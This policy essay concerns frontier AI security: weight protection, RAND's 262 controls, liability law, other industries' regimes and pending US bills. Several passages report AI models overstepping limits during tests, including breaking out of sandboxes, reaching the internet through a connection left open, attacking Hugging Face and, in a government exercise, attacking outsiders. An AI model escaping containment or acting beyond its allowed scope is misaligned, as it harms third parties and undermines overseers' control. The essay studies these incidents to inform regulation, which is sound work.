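On 30 November, four days before the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, moved from November to January. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as wanting to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

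Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own, partly written by Claude.

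These steps resemble the SL5 standard on a smaller scale, with separate clusters for the weights and less trust in outside suppliers. According to Mathur, Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, but many of them must have existed while the company described its weights as highly protected against most attackers.

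### Ratings and promises

Anthropic may be keeping its voluntary promise even if the rating is right. Its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from employees with access to the weights, so a company vulnerable only to its own staff could meet that standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% for setting measurable security thresholds, because the closest thing to a number in its framework was a vague estimate of how much to spend. With a list of 262 controls, a company could easily answer that criticism by reporting how many it has in place.

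OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a class of attacker, so the rating can hardly contradict it. But both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice, whose minimum security goal covers roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A company rated below SL3 could therefore fall short of that goal. If the assessments are accurate, at least one of the two companies may not have reached the minimum it agreed to.

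That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a company could lack a few of RAND's listed controls and make up for them in other ways, which the code allows. But the AI Office now has good reason to ask both which of the 262 controls they lack and what they have instead.

### Whether a published list raises the standard

A court deciding what was reasonable, or a regulator interpreting "adequate", can now consult a specific, public list of controls that is supposedly feasible within a year. Nobody has to adopt the list, and lawyers will disagree about how much it changes, with good arguments on both sides.

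Judges have used documents with no legal force in this way before. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), which arose from a fatal construction accident, New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider published safety codes as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof of it. In *FTC v. Wyndham*, the appeals court noted that the FTC had published a data security guidebook. The guidebook did not make any practice compulsory, but it advised against several things the hotel company was accused of doing. The court saw this as one reason Wyndham should have known its security might be unlawful.

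A list also makes several steps of a negligence claim easier, because it shows that the danger was known and that a precaution existed. RAND's estimate of six to twelve months is evidence of the burden of precautions, a part of Learned Hand's formula for which claimants previously had little evidence. The claimant can rely on just one of the 262 controls, if the developer had left it out and it would have stopped the theft. A list also helps regulators write more specific orders. The FTC lost *LabMD* because its order was too vague to enforce, but an order to require two people's approval for every command that copies weights would be fairly clear.

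However, RAND's list is weaker than the guidebook in *Wyndham* because RAND is a research institute and not a regulator. In 2024, RAND asked readers not to treat its benchmarks as requirements. In its report on a companion scale for protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, RAND likewise calls the scale "descriptive rather than prescriptive". When RAND studied how to get developers to adopt stronger security, it looked to the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, where standards are enforced, which suggests that publishing a list is not enough.

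There is also no consensus yet on how to protect weights. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies, among others, establish agreed guidelines and test them in a government facility. A developer could cite this as evidence that experts still consider the question open. It could add that the six-to-twelve-month estimate is untested, and that SL3 may be harder to reach than RAND thinks if two of the richest developers haven't reached it.

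That last point is weaker than it looks, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can't excuse a missing precaution just by showing that its rivals lacked it too. Either side could cite Anthropic's six-week delay. A defendant would say it shows how burdensome good security is when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while a claimant would say it shows that a developer can stop and fix its security when it decides to.

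The stronger objection is that an organisation using NIST's catalogue is supposed to adjust it to its own systems, so a missing control may reflect a sensible choice. A developer that had recorded its reasons for omitting a control would be in a much better position than one that had never looked at the list. Causation also limits how much a missing control matters. If a thief gets in with a bribed employee's login, it makes no difference that the company had skipped a control on portable disks.

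RAND's list probably raises what the law expects for stored weights, most of all for inexpensive controls that a company omitted without explanation. It will matter more after August 2027, when the twelve months are over. The SL5 standard changes much less for now, because it is preliminary and some of the chips it requires don't exist. Still, a developer that expects to need SL5 by 2029 would find it hard to justify not having started. Neither list adds much on containing tests, because a developer could install every control for stored weights and still let a model under test reach the internet.

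Following a list can also give a developer a legal defence. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that SL3 was never designed to protect, a developer with all 262 controls in place would still tell a court that it had done everything the experts asked. Anthropic's own recommendation of roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research would be good evidence against that defence.

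## 2025 to December 2026: proposals to write the requirements into law

RAND's 262 controls are voluntary, and a court may or may not treat them as the measure of reasonable care. Congress could end much of this uncertainty by making such a list compulsory or by letting a regulator write one. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined how this has worked in other American industries.

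### What other industries' rules achieved

The study covers security rules for organisations as different as nuclear plants and shops that take card payments. Some of the rules are compulsory, while others apply only to companies that want a benefit such as a government contract.

| Regime | How it sets requirements | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 18 security outcomes; each site plans how to reach them | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unrevised for more than a decade |
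| Electricity grid | An industry body writes standards and the government approves them | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| Nuclear plants | Operators need a licence, which the regulator can revoke | Incident reports help inspectors decide where to go |
| Contractors with classified information | Detailed procedures | Clear, but a barrier for small firms |
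| Other defence contractors | Cybersecurity clauses in contracts | Companies that certified themselves had serious gaps |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Three tiers, by the harm a breach could do | Approvals ran late, so some agencies used uncertified services |
| Health records | A mix of fixed rules and each organisation's own risk assessment | Too few investigators |
| Payment cards | 12 detailed requirements, with alternatives allowed | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure businesses got certificates |

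The electricity case looks most like frontier AI. After a huge blackout in 1965, the industry set up voluntary reliability measures. The body overseeing them could not force anyone to comply, and it eventually asked Congress for help. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023 also could not be enforced.

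A regulator's legal powers achieve little without staff to use them. More than a million organisations must follow the health-record rules, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, and at one point there were only 60, while complaints and breaches rose. A regulator of frontier AI would have a much easier job because it would inspect only a few companies, but it would have to compete with them to hire people who understand both AI and security.

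In the cases they studied, Mitch and colleagues found that regimes with weak leadership, vague requirements, poor checks or feeble penalties get less compliance. They could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because little data on that is public. Another limitation is that they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI laboratories.

They then designed four options for AI. Under the most demanding, Congress would require every developer above a computing threshold to meet security standards that include protection against state attackers. Government staff would inspect sites and try to break in, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. The second option would make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify its own members. Under the fourth, companies would regulate themselves,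 and the government would help develop security standards without imposing them and give developers more access to its intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks.

RAND rated the first option high for security and likely compliance, but the most burdensome for industry. It rated the last option low for security and the least burdensome. RAND did not choose a best option because it thought the choice depended mainly on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI is. It noted in 2025 that there was little precedent for a private developer's security lapse causing serious harm to society. The attack on Hugging Face is now a small, imperfect precedent, though it came from a badly contained test rather than stolen weights.

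### Voluntary access, backed by export controls

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements, but its attitude to the risks changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

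On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

This kind of rule gives a security team little help. The government has shown that it can take a model off the market, so companies have strong reason to cooperate, but they can't look up what level of protection would satisfy it. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Access before release also would not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

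Later steps were similarly mixed. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that President Trump called an agreement on AI safety principles "morally binding". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence") then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Without a common standard, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

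### Three bills in Congress

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have required developers to give the Department of Energy their weights, code and training data on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as creating a secure testing programme that would supply Congress with evidence. However, each handover of weights would create another copy to protect, and RAND's first recommendation for preventing theft was to keep fewer copies.

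By early December 2026 there were three newer, competing proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced 23 July; revision outlined 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft published 2 December |
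| Standard | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Unreleased models | July text: emergency orders can restrict internal use | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal deployment |

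The FRONTIER Act's clearest contribution to protecting weights is in reporting. The July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act*, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident. California's definition applies only if somebody dies or is injured. Under the July text, even an undetected theft would be an incident as soon as it happened, although the developer would have to detect it before reporting it.

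The bill covers prevention of the theft in less detail. According to the office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These requirements could stop a company from publishing a framework that names no attackers, but they would not have to specify how strong the company's defences must be. That would fit Hashim and colleagues' description of the revised bill as having no binding standards. The full text of the revision was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

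An earlier, broader draft from June dealt with model weights more directly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures protecting them. For AI security in general, the draft relied on voluntary guidelines from the Commerce Department's AI centre, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office.

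**Internal testing.** *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new containment language in the bill in August because of the Hugging Face attack. The bill's July text already treated loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. That reading fits a case like OpenAI's more clearly than Anthropic's, where the models used an internet connection the testers had left open and kept working on the task they had been given.

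A duty to report an escape does not require a developer to build a good sandbox. The July text came closer to such a requirement by providing for emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that these orders could suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model. An official who had known about the warnings at OpenAI in May and June could have used such an order to stop the tests.

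The SAFE AI Act goes further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally, so deciding never to sell the model would not exempt it. The timing leaves a problem, because a hacking test used to decide whether a model is safe to deploy must happen before deployment, and the events of July showed that containment matters then.

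The draft's liability rule may help more with that. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the rule applied even to careful developers, it would work like strict liability, and Hugging Face would have a simpler claim than it has under negligence law.

Putting evaluators inside the company avoids the extra copy of the weights that the 2025 bill would have required. But it gives more people access to sensitive systems, so the evaluators would need the same vetting as the company's own staff. Tests run by public servants can also be unsafe, since AISI's agents attacked outsiders during a government-run exercise.

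The idea has support in the industry. Dario Amodei's 30 November outline for legislation includes evaluators with "employee-like access" and risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In September, Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, praised independent monitors inside companies. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) argued that a law should require every company to have them.

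Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI policy would take. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later, in about July 2028 even if the Act passed in January 2027.

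### What explicit rules would gain

Supporters of explicit rules want companies to know what the law expects. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed procedures for classified information were easier to understand and follow because they made clear what was expected. A clear rule also protects a company from learning in court, after a theft, that it misread "adequate".

The bills would provide this certainty only indirectly. Hashim and colleagues, who compare the bills, mention no list of controls for stored weights in any of them, and both FRONTIER's July text and the SAFE AI draft leave important standards to officials. Developers would still have to wait to learn how many people may handle the weights, but at least a regulator would decide this in advance and for everyone.

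A common rule also sets a minimum standard that all competitors must meet. Schiff sees a "collective action problem", in which a company that spends time on safety falls behind one that doesn't. RAND found the same reasoning in the payment-card industry, where businesses accepted shared standards because one careless member could hurt the rest.

Minimum security requirements in US law would not bind Chinese developers, and RAND warned that strict rules could give them an advantage. This objection is only partly right for weight security, because although good security slows American companies down, a stolen model could save a foreign rival years of work.

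The evidence is strongest for inspection. The health department at first relied largely on organisations' own assessments, and when it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures to follow the rules. The Defense Department let contractors assess their own compliance until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor login, a measure that RAND puts at SL1. Many of those contractors now need an outside assessment. Frontier developers are richer and more skilled than most of these organisations, but outsiders learned of their reported ratings in December only because two anonymous people talked to a newspaper.

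### What explicit rules could cost

The chemical-plant rules set outcomes and let each plant choose its measures, which is the flexibility recommended by critics who say that fixed lists age quickly. Some plants still found the old cybersecurity guidance irrelevant, because nobody had revised it. In 2023 the regime's legal authority expired, and the government could no longer enforce the rules. Any AI rule, strict or flexible, needs a body with a duty to update it and a budget for doing so. The title alone of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests that the July bill was weak on this point.

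A stronger version of the objection is that some of the rules can't yet be written well. In a critique of the June draft, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors do not exist. It also warns that Congress could cancel state laws years before replacing them. The move to leave stronger state laws in place removes much of that danger but does not fix the shortage of assessors. That shortage could create a queue like the one cloud companies faced for federal approval, which agencies bypassed.

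This objection is stronger for containing a model under test than for protecting stored weights. To write rules for stored weights, a regulator could start from decades of ordinary security practice and RAND's list. The first detailed US government guidance on containment dates from October 2026, and developers are still finding out which of their new containment controls work.

Security rules place a heavier burden on smaller firms. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told officials and researchers that the rules for defence work kept them out of the market. Flexible rules were also difficult for small organisations. Small health-care providers struggled to carry out the risk assessments that replaced fixed instructions. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few small companies can afford. It is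 harder to set rules for the firms that test models for these developers, because a rule loose enough for a small evaluator to follow may not adequately protect the model it is testing.

The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate does not measure the cost of guarding a few data centres.

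The most serious worry is that compliance will replace security. One expert told RAND that companies under rigid rules may treat them as a checklist and assume that completing it makes them secure. The payment-card certificates show that an outside check can make this worse by certifying an insecure business as secure. Before July, an inspector with a checklist would probably have approved OpenAI's sandbox, because it had no direct connection to the internet.

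Several of the regimes RAND studied deal with this by fixing a few basic measures in detail and setting outcomes for the rest. For weights, a regulator could require that two people approve every full copy and that the company keep a register of where the copies are, and leave the design of the network to the company. For a testing environment, it would make more sense to require that a model cannot reach systems outside its assigned scope, and to have a skilled team or another model try to break out before the test begins.
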